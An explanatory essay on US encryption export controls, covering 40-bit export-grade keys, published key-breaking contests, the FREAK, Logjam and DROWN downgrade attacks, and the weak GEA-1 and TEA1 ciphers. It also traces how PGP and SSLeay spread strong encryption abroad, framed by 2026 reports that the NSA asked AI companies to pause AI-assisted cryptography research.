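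Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had already confirmed to journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The centre had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, so outside cryptographers still had nothing to check.

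On the same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Google had also paused and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported the request but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and build on it. The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause.

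The NSA was considering going further. According to Reuters' sources, it had shown the companies proposed rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency the first look at significant code-breaking results. Other proposals would limit customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

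Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She welcomed coordination with security agencies, though, and accepted that researchers should be careful about disclosing attacks on systems in use, to allow time for repairs. She argued that people trust an encryption algorithm because experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is a standard one among cryptographers. Anthropic and OpenAI cited it in their statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said the government was right to decide how companies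 conduct such sensitive work and who sees the results.

### What differs from the 1970s

The case for secrecy is stronger in 2026 because the companies discovered an attack on encryption that is still in use. Publishing it could help thieves and spies until users replace that encryption, so the need for secrecy should shrink as they switch. Diffie and Hellman's paper showed people how to protect their messages, and suppressing it would have left businesses less secure. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030.

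This reasoning supports withholding the methods for a time, but it does not settle whether the companies should stop looking for weaknesses. If they stop, defenders will not learn which other algorithms are weak, but if they continue, a foreign intelligence service could steal the results instead of having to do the research itself. The choice depends on how well the companies can guard their findings and how soon others could discover the same things.

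On the second point, the evidence does not favor the NSA. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not said whether these were the same ones. A rival in the 1970s needed a gifted mathematician, but one in 2026 may need mainly a capable enough model and the computing power to run it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The gap may be wider for this work, since the American companies used unreleased models. Even so, an American pause slows a Chinese laboratory only by denying it results to steal.

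For now, however, the knowledge is much easier to contain than it was in 1977. Hellman's ideas were already in print when Meyer wrote, and thousands of people soon had the RSA report. Only a few companies and governments have the 2026 findings. These companies also have reasons to cooperate that a tenured professor did not have. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that wants to release its next model may find it hard to refuse a request from the same government, even if no law requires it to comply.

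When a company agrees to keep quiet, the courts also have no dispute to rule on. The 1978 opinion would become relevant if the government made the NSA's proposals compulsory and a researcher objected. Officials might then rely on the exception for a grave and immediate threat. They have said that the discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat, but they could argue that publishing the methods would create one.

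Researchers inside the companies have less say than academics had under the study group's scheme. An academic could appeal to a committee mostly chosen outside the NSA, and could still publish if the committee ruled against them. Some of the cryptographers working on these findings are not American, and one of Reuters' sources said the government might classify their work in a way that would bar them from seeing it.

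## What happened to products limited to weak encryption?

Researchers could publish strong encryption, but companies could not freely sell it abroad. From 1992, a company that wanted quick permission to export ordinary software had to limit its encryption to a 40-bit key. Attackers could soon break these "export-grade" products cheaply, and some of the weak options remained in web servers, telephones and police radios long after the rules changed.

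### The 40-bit rule

The 40-bit limit came from an agreement that the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, reached on 17 July 1992, as Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reported. The agreement was much narrower than a bill that Mel Levine, a Democratic congressman from California, had introduced to allow the export of any commercially available encryption program. It let companies export programs after a review of seven or fifteen days if the programs used one of two algorithms, RC2 or RC4, with a key of no more than 40 bits. RSA Data Security owned both algorithms and kept their workings secret. Companies still needed the NSA's consent to export anything else, though they could meet the agency twice a year to ask for looser rules. The State Department continued to block exports of mass-market software with 56-bit DES.

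Nobody in the industry seems to have thought 40-bit keys were strong. Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* quotes RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, as saying that a computer running 100 million instructions a second could break a message in a year. Bidzos thought the most likely attackers were engineers misusing their employers' computers at night. Avadis Tevanian of the computer maker NeXT calculated that a few hundred of his company's workstations could break a message in a day. Eugene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, inferred that the NSA either wanted encryption to be difficult and expensive to use or already knew how to break these two algorithms.

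Companies responded by making two editions of the same product. Netscape, which sold the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, had designed SSL, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Its US edition used 128-bit symmetric keys and public keys of 1,024 bits or more. The international edition cut these to 40 and 512 bits. It still created a 128-bit key for each connection but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to find only the other 40. The US edition took extra effort to get, so many Americans settled for the international one.

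Lotus Notes, a program for email and shared documents, also came in two editions. *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (Kaufman, 1996), a description of the product by one of its developers, reports that when the two editions communicated, they used the longest key both supported. Messages from an American office with the stronger edition to a colleague abroad with the weaker one therefore had only export-grade encryption.

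### How long a search takes

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine to find DES keys by trying them one after another. EFF put the machine's speed at more than 88 billion keys a second, and the designers' page, now on the site of the chip company Rambus, gives more than 92 billion. At 90 billion keys a second, a full search would take the following times.

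| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion (2^40) | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion (2^56) | 9.3 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 (2^128) | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

On average, an attacker finds the key halfway through the search. For a 128-bit key, this makes no practical difference, because the full search would take more than eight billion times the age of the universe.

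EFF's chips could test only DES keys, and RC4 needs more preparation for each key. But a 1996 expert report estimated that such differences between ciphers were equivalent to at most about eight extra bits of key length. Eight bits multiply the work by 256, which would turn twelve seconds into 52 minutes.

Search speed may also explain why the NSA could accept 40-bit keys. A machine that takes six seconds on average to find a 40-bit key can open about 14,000 messages a day, enough to search a stream of traffic for the interesting ones. With 56-bit keys, the same machine would open about six a month. This is only an inference about the NSA's motives, since the National Research Council could find no analysis behind the 40-bit limit.

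### Breaking keys in public

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney posted a recording of an encrypted Netscape session and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, found the key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. Another group had found it two hours earlier. *WhiSSLing in the Dark* (1995) reported Netscape's reply that an attacker would have to repeat the whole effort for the next message. Netscape estimated that the computing time cost about $10,000 and said there were cheaper ways to steal a credit card number. Doligez disputed the $10,000 but agreed that the break had almost no technical implications, since the number of keys had never been a secret.

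Netscape's estimate was soon outdated. That December a small Massachusetts company, Integrated Computing Engines, broke a 40-bit key in under eight days on one $83,000 computer, according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). The company calculated that breaking each key cost $584.

From January 1997, RSA Data Security ran contests with cash prizes for breaking encryption. The company sold encryption and wanted to export stronger versions, so it had a commercial interest in showing that short keys were weak. The table draws mostly on Clayton's list in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*. For two of the DES contests, EFF (1999) gives times that differ from Clayton's by a few days.

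| Date | Key | Time | Equipment and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 1995 | 40-bit | 8 days | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers; $10,000 by Netscape's estimate |
| Aug 1995 | 40-bit | 32 hours | Computers belonging to about 200 volunteers |
| Dec 1995 | 40-bit | Under 8 days | One $83,000 computer; $584 a key |
| Jan 1997 | 40-bit | 3.5 hours | About 250 idle university machines |
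| Feb 1997 | 48-bit | 13 days | Up to 5,000 machines at once |
| June 1997 | 56-bit (DES) | About 3 months | Up to 14,000 volunteers' machines in a day |
| Oct 1997 | 56-bit (RC5) | 8 to 9 months | Tens of thousands of machines |
| Feb 1998 | 56-bit (DES) | About 40 days | Tens of thousands of machines |
| July 1998 | 56-bit (DES) | 56 hours | EFF's machine, built for under $250,000 |
| Jan 1999 | 56-bit (DES) | 22 hours 15 minutes | EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs |

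Luck accounts for some of the variation, but the trend is clear enough. The winners searched 88 percent of the keys in February 1998 before finding the right one, and 22 percent in January 1999. Ian Goldberg, the Berkeley graduate student who won the 40-bit contest in 1997, stressed in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (1997) that students and employees at many large institutions could get the same computing power at little cost.

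Goldberg's result refuted any claim that 40 bits protected valuable information, but the first DES breaks left the government an argument. An attacker who needs help from thousands of strangers on the internet can hardly keep the attack secret. Whitfield Diffie made this point when EFF announced its result in July 1998, and added that a machine in a private room can be used secretly. EFF wrote that it had built the machine to refute officials who claimed that governments could not read DES messages, or that multimillion-dollar networks of computers would need months to read each one. EFF's machine would need less than five days per message on average.

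The contests did not show that criminals were breaking export-grade encryption, and Netscape was probably right that a thief in 1995 had easier options. The danger was more serious for information that would still be valuable years later, because an eavesdropper could record a message and wait until computers were cheap enough to break the encryption.

### The 1996 report on key lengths

Companies had a better guide than the contests to what an attacker could afford. In November 1995 seven experts, including Diffie and Ronald Rivest, met for a day in Chicago to work out how long a symmetric key needed to be. Two months later, their report *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) set out what attackers with different budgets could achieve with the technology of late 1995.

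| Attacker's budget | Average time for a 40-bit key | Average time for a 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| $400 (one programmable chip on a card) | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 (programmable chips) | 12 minutes | 18 months |
| $300,000 (custom chips) | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million (custom chips) | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

If the $400 card ran continuously for three years, recovering each 40-bit key would cost eight cents. The experts concluded that 40-bit keys offered "virtually no protection" and that DES was becoming inadequate. They recommended at least 75 bits against the best-funded attackers of the day. To keep information safe for 20 years, they added 14 bits, assuming that the computing power a given sum could buy would double every 18 months, and rounded the total up to 90.

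They also argued that companies had no economic reason to use weak encryption, because encrypting with a 128-bit key took little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. It was simplest to protect all information at the level the most sensitive information required. Making a separate, weaker edition of a product meant spending extra money.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the controls, paid for the meeting, and Rivest had helped found RSA Data Security. The report's estimates do look somewhat high. Clayton thinks its figures for the speed of programmable chips were too high, by enough to change the necessary key length by a couple of bits. EFF's machine cost nearly as much as the $300,000 machine in the report but was about 37 times slower, a difference of about five bits, though most of EFF's money went on one-off research and design. A 40-bit key is still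 weak after either correction. If the $300,000 machine took 37 times as long as the experts thought, it would still find one in under seven seconds.

### Grading strength by user

A single limit on the strength of all exported encryption gave a foreign bank the same weak protection as a foreign drug trafficker. Two schemes were meant to improve on this. One made encryption easier for the US government to break than for anyone else, and the other allowed stronger encryption for approved websites.

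Lotus and its parent, IBM, negotiated the first of these arrangements for the international edition of Notes, released in 1996. The program chose a random 64-bit key for each message, encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key supplied by the US government, and attached the result to the message. An ordinary attacker had to search all 64 bits, which would have taken EFF's machine six and a half years. The government could use its private key to recover the 24 bits and search the remaining 40 in twelve seconds. To stop users from removing the attachment, the recipient's copy of Notes recalculated it and would not decrypt the message if it was missing or wrong. The arrangement resembled key escrow, except that the government received only part of the key and had to search for the rest.

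Kaufman presented the scheme as the best security Lotus could legally give foreign customers, but said the company still opposed the regulations. Ray Ozzie, who had developed Notes, told *The Wall Street Journal* that Lotus had been "desperate enough" to seek a short-term solution because customers said Lotus could no longer call the system secure.

Some of the customers did not know about the deal. *Secret Swedish E-Mail Can Be Read by the U.S.A* (Laurin and Froste, November 1997) reported that Notes had between 400,000 and 500,000 users in Sweden, including all 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax agency employees and staff at the defence department. The defence department's head of data security learned of the arrangement from the reporters. Lotus had announced it publicly almost two years earlier, but people who handled state secrets had not heard about it. A Lotus vice president confirmed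 the details, but the company could not say which US agencies held the government's key or what rules governed its use. Swedish businesses worried, with reason, about leaks from inside those agencies, because anyone who stole that one private key could have reduced the encryption of every message sent with the international edition to 40-bit strength.

The second scheme, Server-Gated Cryptography, relied on an exception for financial transactions. Netscape and Microsoft built 128-bit encryption into their export browsers but left it switched off. A bank could buy a special certificate, a digital document that verifies a website's identity, from one of the few issuers the browsers accepted. When a customer visited the bank's site, the browser connected with weak encryption, recognised the certificate and switched to 128 bits. On sites without such a certificate, the browser kept using weak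 encryption.

This helped online banking, because banks did not have to persuade every foreign customer to install different software. In 1999 the US government extended eligibility to online merchants, healthcare organisations and insurers. But only approved websites could turn on strong encryption, so a newspaper, a charity or a private person's email service could not offer it to users. The scheme also gave a few certificate companies a profitable monopoly. They charged extra for the special certificates, and some kept selling them after January 2000, when browser makers could export full-strength software and the certificates became unnecessary for anyone with an up-to-date browser. Governments and companies that now offer their most capable AI models only to approved users face the same problem of deciding who qualifies.

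### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

Weak encryption remained in products after the limit was lifted. For a US browser to connect to a foreign server, or the reverse, both had to support export-grade options, so Netscape's engineers wrote them into SSL. The options carried over into its successor, TLS, which the internet's standards body adopted in 1999. After the rules changed in 2000, many operators left the options on so that old browsers would still work. Modern browsers did not request them, and for fifteen years they seemed harmless.

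In March 2015 researchers from INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA announced the FREAK attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who helped coordinate the disclosure, explained in *Attack of the week* (2015) that several common browsers had a bug that made them accept a 512-bit export key they had not requested. Someone who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website, such as a malicious Wi-Fi operator, could trick the site into offering such a key. After breaking the key, the attacker could read or alter traffic between them.

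In 1999 a team with 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer needed more than seven months to break one 512-bit RSA key. By 2015 researchers could do it for about $100, and one of the keys they broke belonged to the NSA's public website, as Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported. Breaking that key let them insert content into the site but gave them no access to the agency's internal network.

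Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for vulnerable servers. When the researchers announced the attack, 36.7 percent of encrypted web servers with certificates that browsers trusted accepted the weak keys, as did 9.6 percent of the million most popular domains. The share of trusted servers soon fell to 6.5 percent as operators changed their settings, but the share of popular domains fell only to 8.5 percent. A week after the announcement, the US Senate's website and the federal government's jobs site were still listed as vulnerable. The risk also depended on the visitor's browser. Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome on Android needed fixes, while Firefox and Chrome on Windows were safe.

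Logjam followed two months later. It exploited a flaw in TLS itself and so affected every modern browser. The attack weakened the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976, which lets two parties agree on a secret key. The server signs its half of the exchange to prove that nobody has tampered with it, but the signature did not cover whether the server was using the normal or the export-grade version. An attacker could therefore pass off a 512-bit exchange as a normal one. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Of those sites, 92 percent used one of two prime numbers built into popular server software. After a week of preparatory computing for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Mail servers were more exposed than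 websites. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) found that nearly 15 percent of those that could encrypt messages in transit were vulnerable.

DROWN followed in March 2016. It exploited servers that still accepted SSLv2, a 1995 version of the protocol that Netscape had replaced within about a year. An attacker who repeatedly used SSLv2's 40-bit export option could decrypt a recorded connection made with modern encryption, if the old and new versions shared a private key. The attack didn't require a flaw in the visitor's browser or in the modern connection. In her slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, Nadia Heninger, one of the Logjam researchers, puts the share of popular sites at risk at 25 percent, more than for either of the earlier attacks.

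These percentages count exposed servers, and nobody knows how many people attackers harmed. Virus Bulletin thought FREAK was poorly suited to ordinary criminals, who seldom control the network between a victim and a website, but very useful to an intelligence service. The policy was meant to protect national security, yet American users and federal websites were among those at risk.

FREAK, Logjam and DROWN are all firmly linked to export rules. Adrian and colleagues state that the protocols included the 512-bit option to comply with US restrictions, and nobody has suggested another reason. In a talk the following year, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian (2016) argued that the regulations had weakened protocol design so much that they were now harming users of modern encryption. But others share the blame. FREAK also depended on a programming error, Logjam on a mistake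 in the protocol's design, and DROWN on an obsolete protocol that operators should have switched off for other reasons. All three depended on operators keeping the weak options for fifteen years after the law had stopped requiring them.

### Weak ciphers in phones and radios

Anyone who read the specifications for web encryption could see which options were weak, but the makers of two European ciphers hid the weakness in algorithms they kept secret.

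GEA-1 encrypted data sent over GPRS, the mobile internet service of the early 2000s. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) had it designed in the late 1990s with a 64-bit key. In 2021 Christof Beierle, Gregor Leander and colleagues, who had obtained the algorithm from an unnamed source, showed that it gave only 40 bits of security. Two of its three internal components could together take on just 2^40 states, so an attacker could avoid searching most of the possible 64-bit keys. The researchers generated a million similar designs at random, found none nearly as weak, and concluded that the designers had weakened GEA-1 deliberately.

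ETSI confirmed this to journalists and attributed the weakness to export regulations that limited the algorithm's strength. Its published requirements for the cipher had also specified that it should be generally exportable. The link to export controls is therefore about as well documented as for the web attacks, though the rules here were presumably those of European governments, which had their own controls. Nobody measured how many people GEA-1 exposed. The exposure was probably greatest in the 2000s, when people sent much of their mobile web traffic and email with no other encryption. ETSI barred GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, yet the researchers found it in several later models, including an iPhone. By then most networks used stronger encryption.

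TEA1 is one of four original ciphers for TETRA, a 1990s radio standard that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. ETSI reserved another of the four for European emergency services and intended TEA1 for commercial users and wider export. Buyers believed it had an 80-bit key. In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, which had extracted the secret algorithm from a radio, revealed that TEA1 shrinks the key to 32 bits before using it. The firm could find such a key in about a minute on an ordinary laptop. The machine EFF built in 1998 could have tried all 4.3 billion possible keys in a twentieth of a second.

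Nobody has published a count of the radios that depend on TEA1, and many TETRA networks use the other ciphers. TEA1's users include operators of critical infrastructure, for whom forged messages may be more dangerous than eavesdropping, since some send commands to remote equipment by radio. ETSI rejected the description of the weakness as a back door and said export controls had determined the cipher's strength. Export controls explain why TEA1 was weak, but ETSI has not identified the rule that limited it to 32 bits. Searching 32 bits takes 1/256 of the work of searching the 40 bits that the United States had been approving for mass-market software since 1992.

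## How did strong encryption spread anyway, and how far was it delayed?

Strong encryption left the United States as copied files and printed books, and foreign programmers also wrote their own. While companies abroad were buying software limited to 40-bit keys, anyone with a modem could get an email program with much stronger encryption for free. Most people still went without strong encryption for years, but the export controls were only one of the reasons.

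### PGP

Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer from Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in the first half of 1991. He hurried because a Senate bill included a non-binding resolution that communications systems should let the government obtain the plain text of messages. He expected a ban on programs like his to follow, and he gave PGP away so that many people would have it before the ban came. Congress dropped the resolution soon after the release.

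On 5 June 1991 Zimmermann sent the program to two friends. One posted it to Peacenet, a network that political activists used worldwide. The other posted it to a Usenet newsgroup, a public discussion board on the internet, and labelled it "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001) that he had thought the label controlled where the posting went. The label was only advisory and had little effect on how Usenet passed messages on.

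Volunteers from around the world then improved the program and released PGP 2.0 in September 1992. The new version had much better encryption than the original, ran on several kinds of computer and came in about ten languages. Its main cipher, IDEA, had a 128-bit key and came from Switzerland, so the United States was restricting the export of a method invented abroad.

Shortly after this release, the US Customs Service began to investigate Zimmermann for breaking the arms-export rules. In November 1994 customs officers detained him at Dulles airport, near Washington, as he returned from a speaking tour. They questioned him without a lawyer although he repeatedly asked for one, according to the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, which he wrote for Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, wrote in *Dubois' correspondence* that prosecutors would have to establish for the first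 time that posting something on the internet was an export.

The US Attorney for Northern California closed the Zimmermann case on 11 January 1996 without charging anyone or giving reasons. Seiger (1996), in *Victory for Zimmermann, Fundamental Privacy Issues Remain*, pointed out that this left the legal question open, so other programmers could still face prosecution. The prosecutor, William Keane, agreed that nothing had changed. He told *The Washington Post* that anyone planning to put encryption on the internet had "better check with the State Department first" (quoted in McCullagh, 1996, *Zimmermann case is dropped*).

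Zimmermann thinks the investigation made PGP more popular. He is not a neutral judge, but the case attracted heavy press coverage and did not stop the program from spreading. The investigation did make some contributors cautious. Hal Finney, who later set the Netscape challenge, had worked on PGP 2.0, but Zimmermann (1995) left his name out of the *Author's preface to the book* of PGP's source code because Finney lived within easy reach of US prosecutors. Zimmermann was also careful about his own statements. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), he wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world, but that saying so during the investigation would have helped prosecutors prove intent.

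According to the same account, Robert Morris, a retired NSA official, told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had been particularly worried about PGP's source code, which could teach many people to write strong public-key software themselves. The remark is second-hand, but it fits the NSA's earlier concern about academic papers.

### Exporting the code as books

PGP's supporters also found a way to export it openly. The State Department had cleared a textbook containing encryption source code but treated similar code on a disk as a weapon, a distinction soon challenged in court. Zimmermann and MIT Press therefore printed all of PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read.

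MIT Press sent the proofs to the State Department on 24 January 1995 and asked it to confirm that the book needed no licence. Robert Prior, the editor, rang every week or two and got no ruling. On 6 June he shipped the book anyway, to customers in places including Europe, Israel, Australia and Japan. That day an official told him informally that the NSA wanted to control it, but would not put this in writing. Two printings sold out, and the government never replied, according to the *Declaration of Robert V. Prior*.

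By September, Hortmann (1995), a mathematician at the University of Bremen, was describing in *new source of PGP sourcecode* how to rebuild PGP by scanning the book of its source code. Hortmann noted that international booksellers seemed to ignore the warning in the foreword that the book might not be exportable.

Activists repeated the exercise on a larger scale for PGP 5.0 in 1997. They took 12 volumes of source code, about 6,000 pages in total, to Norway to scan. More than 70 people from across Europe spent over 1,000 hours on the work, according to Financial Cryptography (2008). The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that a copy of the program had already appeared on a Dutch server, presumably because someone had exported it illegally. The scanning therefore did little to make the program more available, but it produced a version that people could use and distribute without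 relying on a smuggled copy.

That mattered more to companies than to individuals. Network Associates, a Californian firm that had acquired PGP, published the source code, and a Swiss developer, cnlab, built a product from it. Network Associates' European subsidiary then licensed the product and sold it abroad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Network Associates Crafts Overseas Deal to Sell Encryption*.

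### Writing it again abroad

Foreign programmers did not need American code, because the specifications were public. Eric Young, an Australian, wrote a free version of Netscape's SSL protocol from the published documents alone, and his colleague Tim Hudson added it to existing programs. Their library, SSLeay, was ready-made code that other programs could use, and it included the full-strength encryption that Netscape could not export. *SSLeay and SSLapps FAQ* (Hudson and Young, 1998) lists servers that kept copies in countries including Finland, South Africa and Japan, and several of these servers updated their copies daily. Once people had downloaded the library, it could not be recalled, which is also true of open-weight AI models.

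The American company C2Net soon used SSLeay in Stronghold, a web server that it could sell worldwide with strong encryption because programmers in Europe and Australia had developed it. When Netscape published its browser's source code in March 1998, it removed all the cryptography to comply with the export rules. Within six months volunteers had used SSLeay to put encryption back. That December another group of programmers started OpenSSL, a free library built on SSLeay (OpenSSL, 2018).

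Other foreign companies sold strong encryption to supplement the weak encryption in American browsers. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) describes a product from Baltimore Technologies, an Irish firm, that diverted the browser's traffic to a separate Java program, which encrypted it with a 128-bit key. Brokat, a German company, offered banks a similar service. A bank's customers could keep their existing browsers, so the bank did not need an American company's permission or a special certificate.

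### American companies move the work offshore

American companies wanted to compete for these customers, but they could not send their engineers abroad to write the same software, because the controls covered technical help as well as products. In May 1997 Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell encryption software made by Elvis+, a Russian company founded by former Soviet space scientists. CNNfn's *Sun may evade U.S. ban* (1997) reported that the software used triple DES and 128-bit ciphers. Sun's lawyers advised that it needed no licence, because it owned 10 percent of Elvis+ and planned to ship the product from distributors outside the United States.

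The Commerce Department nevertheless began to examine whether Sun had given Elvis+ technical assistance, which would have brought the software under US control. *NSA Requests Source Code From Elvis+* (Gage, 1997) reports that the NSA asked both companies for the source code and that Elvis+ refused to hand over all of it. Sun had expected to start selling in August, but the following March the review was still open and the product was still on hold. The review had delayed the product about as effectively as a refusal would have. A Sun vice president told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company sold many computers to the government and wanted to be a "good citizen" (reproduced in EKR, 1998, *Sun to hold Elvis+ export*). He saw signs that the Commerce Department had found no irregularities.

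In January 1999, after months of talks with the Commerce Department, RSA Data Security opened a subsidiary in Brisbane and hired Young and Hudson, whose SSLeay became the basis of its first full-strength security toolkit for worldwide sale. The government allowed the sales on the condition that the products contain no American technology and that no US employee work on them, according to American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley*. Bidzos, RSA's president, played down the export rules as a motive for the move. But Tech Monitor reported that, under those rules, RSA could compete worldwide with firms such as Baltimore only by moving production offshore.

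### Counting foreign products

Opponents had long argued that foreign encryption products made the controls pointless, and several surveys tried to count these products. Trusted Information Systems, a US security company, kept a list from April 1993 to December 1997. Hoffman and colleagues, at George Washington University and Network Associates, updated the list's foreign entries in 1999. They posted a request for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar compiled a new list for *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), mainly by asking readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter and searching Wikipedia and app stores.

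| Survey | Foreign products | US products | Where the foreign products came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Information Systems, December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 29 countries |
| Hoffman and colleagues, May 1999 | 805 | Not recounted | 35 countries, led by Britain (139) and Germany (104) |
| Schneier and colleagues, February 2016 | 546 | 304 | More than 50 countries, led by Germany (112) and Britain (54) |

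The surveys missed products, so their counts are minimums. The counts are also a poor guide to trends. In only three weeks, Hoffman and colleagues found 149 more foreign products than the 1997 list contained, but some of the increase may reflect better searching. The lower count for 2016 does not show that the industry had shrunk, because the methods differed and very few of the 1999 products reappeared.

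The count of 805 also overstates how common strong encryption was. Hoffman and colleagues identified at least 167 products, about a fifth, that used ciphers stronger than DES. Many of the others used DES, which EFF had already broken. Still, 167 products gave a foreign bank looking for strong encryption plenty of choice, which undermines any claim that it was available only from the United States.

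Quality is harder to judge. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that foreign and American products were comparable on average, based on products that Network Associates' staff had bought or downloaded over several years. They had an interest in this answer, because Network Associates sold encryption and Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study. Schneier and colleagues reached the same view from marketing materials, which can show that a product uses a good cipher but not that its programmers used it correctly. Their argument that cryptography is an international academic discipline is more persuasive. They also note that American products have many security flaws.

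None of the surveys measured use, so a program with a dozen customers counted as much as one with millions. According to Schneier and colleagues, most of the 1999 products were available only by mail. In their own survey, they found that American products were the most widely used, even though nearly two-thirds came from elsewhere. They still describe the 1999 study as proof that export restrictions "did nothing" to reduce the availability of encryption worldwide. A count of products cannot prove this, because nobody knows how many products there would have been, or how many people would have used them, if American companies had been free to export.

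### Evidence that the controls delayed adoption

The best evidence for delay comes from a study of the international market that the Commerce Department and the NSA completed in January 1996 (quoted by Hoffman and colleagues). It found that the American software industry still dominated world markets, and that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. It did not find foreign companies supplying the missing security. Where strong encryption was not available, customers mostly kept buying American software.

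This is roughly what officials had hoped for when they argued that people use the encryption that comes with their software. Both agencies supported the controls, so they had a reason to play down the damage to business. Their finding that the controls were making ordinary software less secure is more credible, because they had little reason to admit it.

Web browsers suggest a delay of roughly five years at most. Americans could get a 128-bit browser from the mid-1990s, while most people abroad had to wait until January 2000 for an equivalent from the same companies. The wait was shorter for customers of banks that had bought a special certificate or a product like Brokat's. For mobile data the delay may have been longer, since the weak GEA-1 cipher stayed in phones for more than a decade. But European export rules were responsible for that cipher, and the 1996 study found that every country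 that was a major producer of commercial encryption controlled exports to some extent, so the United States could not have caused as much delay by itself.

### Other reasons people went without encryption

Patents also slowed adoption, mainly inside the United States, the only country where RSA's patent covered its public-key system. Hudson and Young warned that American businesses using a free web server with SSLeay would probably need to buy a licence from RSA. According to Inf's Lair (2017), C2Net had to pay for the patent until it expired in 2000. The patent limited what Americans could use free, while the export controls restricted what foreigners could buy from American companies. Both obstacles disappeared in the same year, so it is difficult to say which had been holding encryption back.

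Running a secure website was also expensive and awkward. Early Netscape browsers trusted certificates from only four issuers, and users could not add others. VeriSign, the main issuer, at first refused to certify servers that used SSLeay unless an outside expert had analysed their cryptography. Even after it relented, Hudson and Young recommended the free server only to people who did not mind "building, configuring and maintaining it yourself". A small business could avoid this by leaving its site unencrypted, and most did. Well into the 2010s, long after the controls and the patent had gone, most web pages were still sent unencrypted.

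PGP makes it easier to separate the effect of the controls from the effects of low demand and poor usability, because people could get it free both in the United States and abroad. If the controls had been the main obstacle to encrypted email, PGP should have become common wherever people could download it, but it never did. Zimmermann wrote in 2001 that PGP was just about the only way anyone encrypted email, but very few people encrypted it at all. PGP users had to install a separate program, manage their keys and persuade their correspondents to do the same.

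Anyone in the United States could also legally buy an encrypted telephone, yet criminal investigators seldom encountered encryption on their wiretaps in 2000. The export controls may still have been partly to blame, since many companies sold Americans the same weak products that they exported. If email programs and telephones had come with strong encryption from the start, they might have protected people who would never have installed PGP. But companies had little reason to build in a feature that few customers were asking for.

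Business customers were an exception. In September 1998 a committee advising the Commerce Department reported that many of them would not buy software without encryption. The committee included industry representatives, who wanted looser rules, but the success of companies like Brokat supports its claim. The controls probably mattered most for these customers, because they wanted encryption and would have bought it from American companies.

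### What the controls achieved

The controls could make strong encryption harder to find and use, but they did not stop determined users. From September 1992 at the latest, a foreigner with a computer and some patience could get it. Zimmermann's declaration describes human-rights groups that used PGP to protect witnesses in Guatemala, Burma and the Balkans. These groups had strong reasons to learn a difficult program, and so did spies and drug traffickers.

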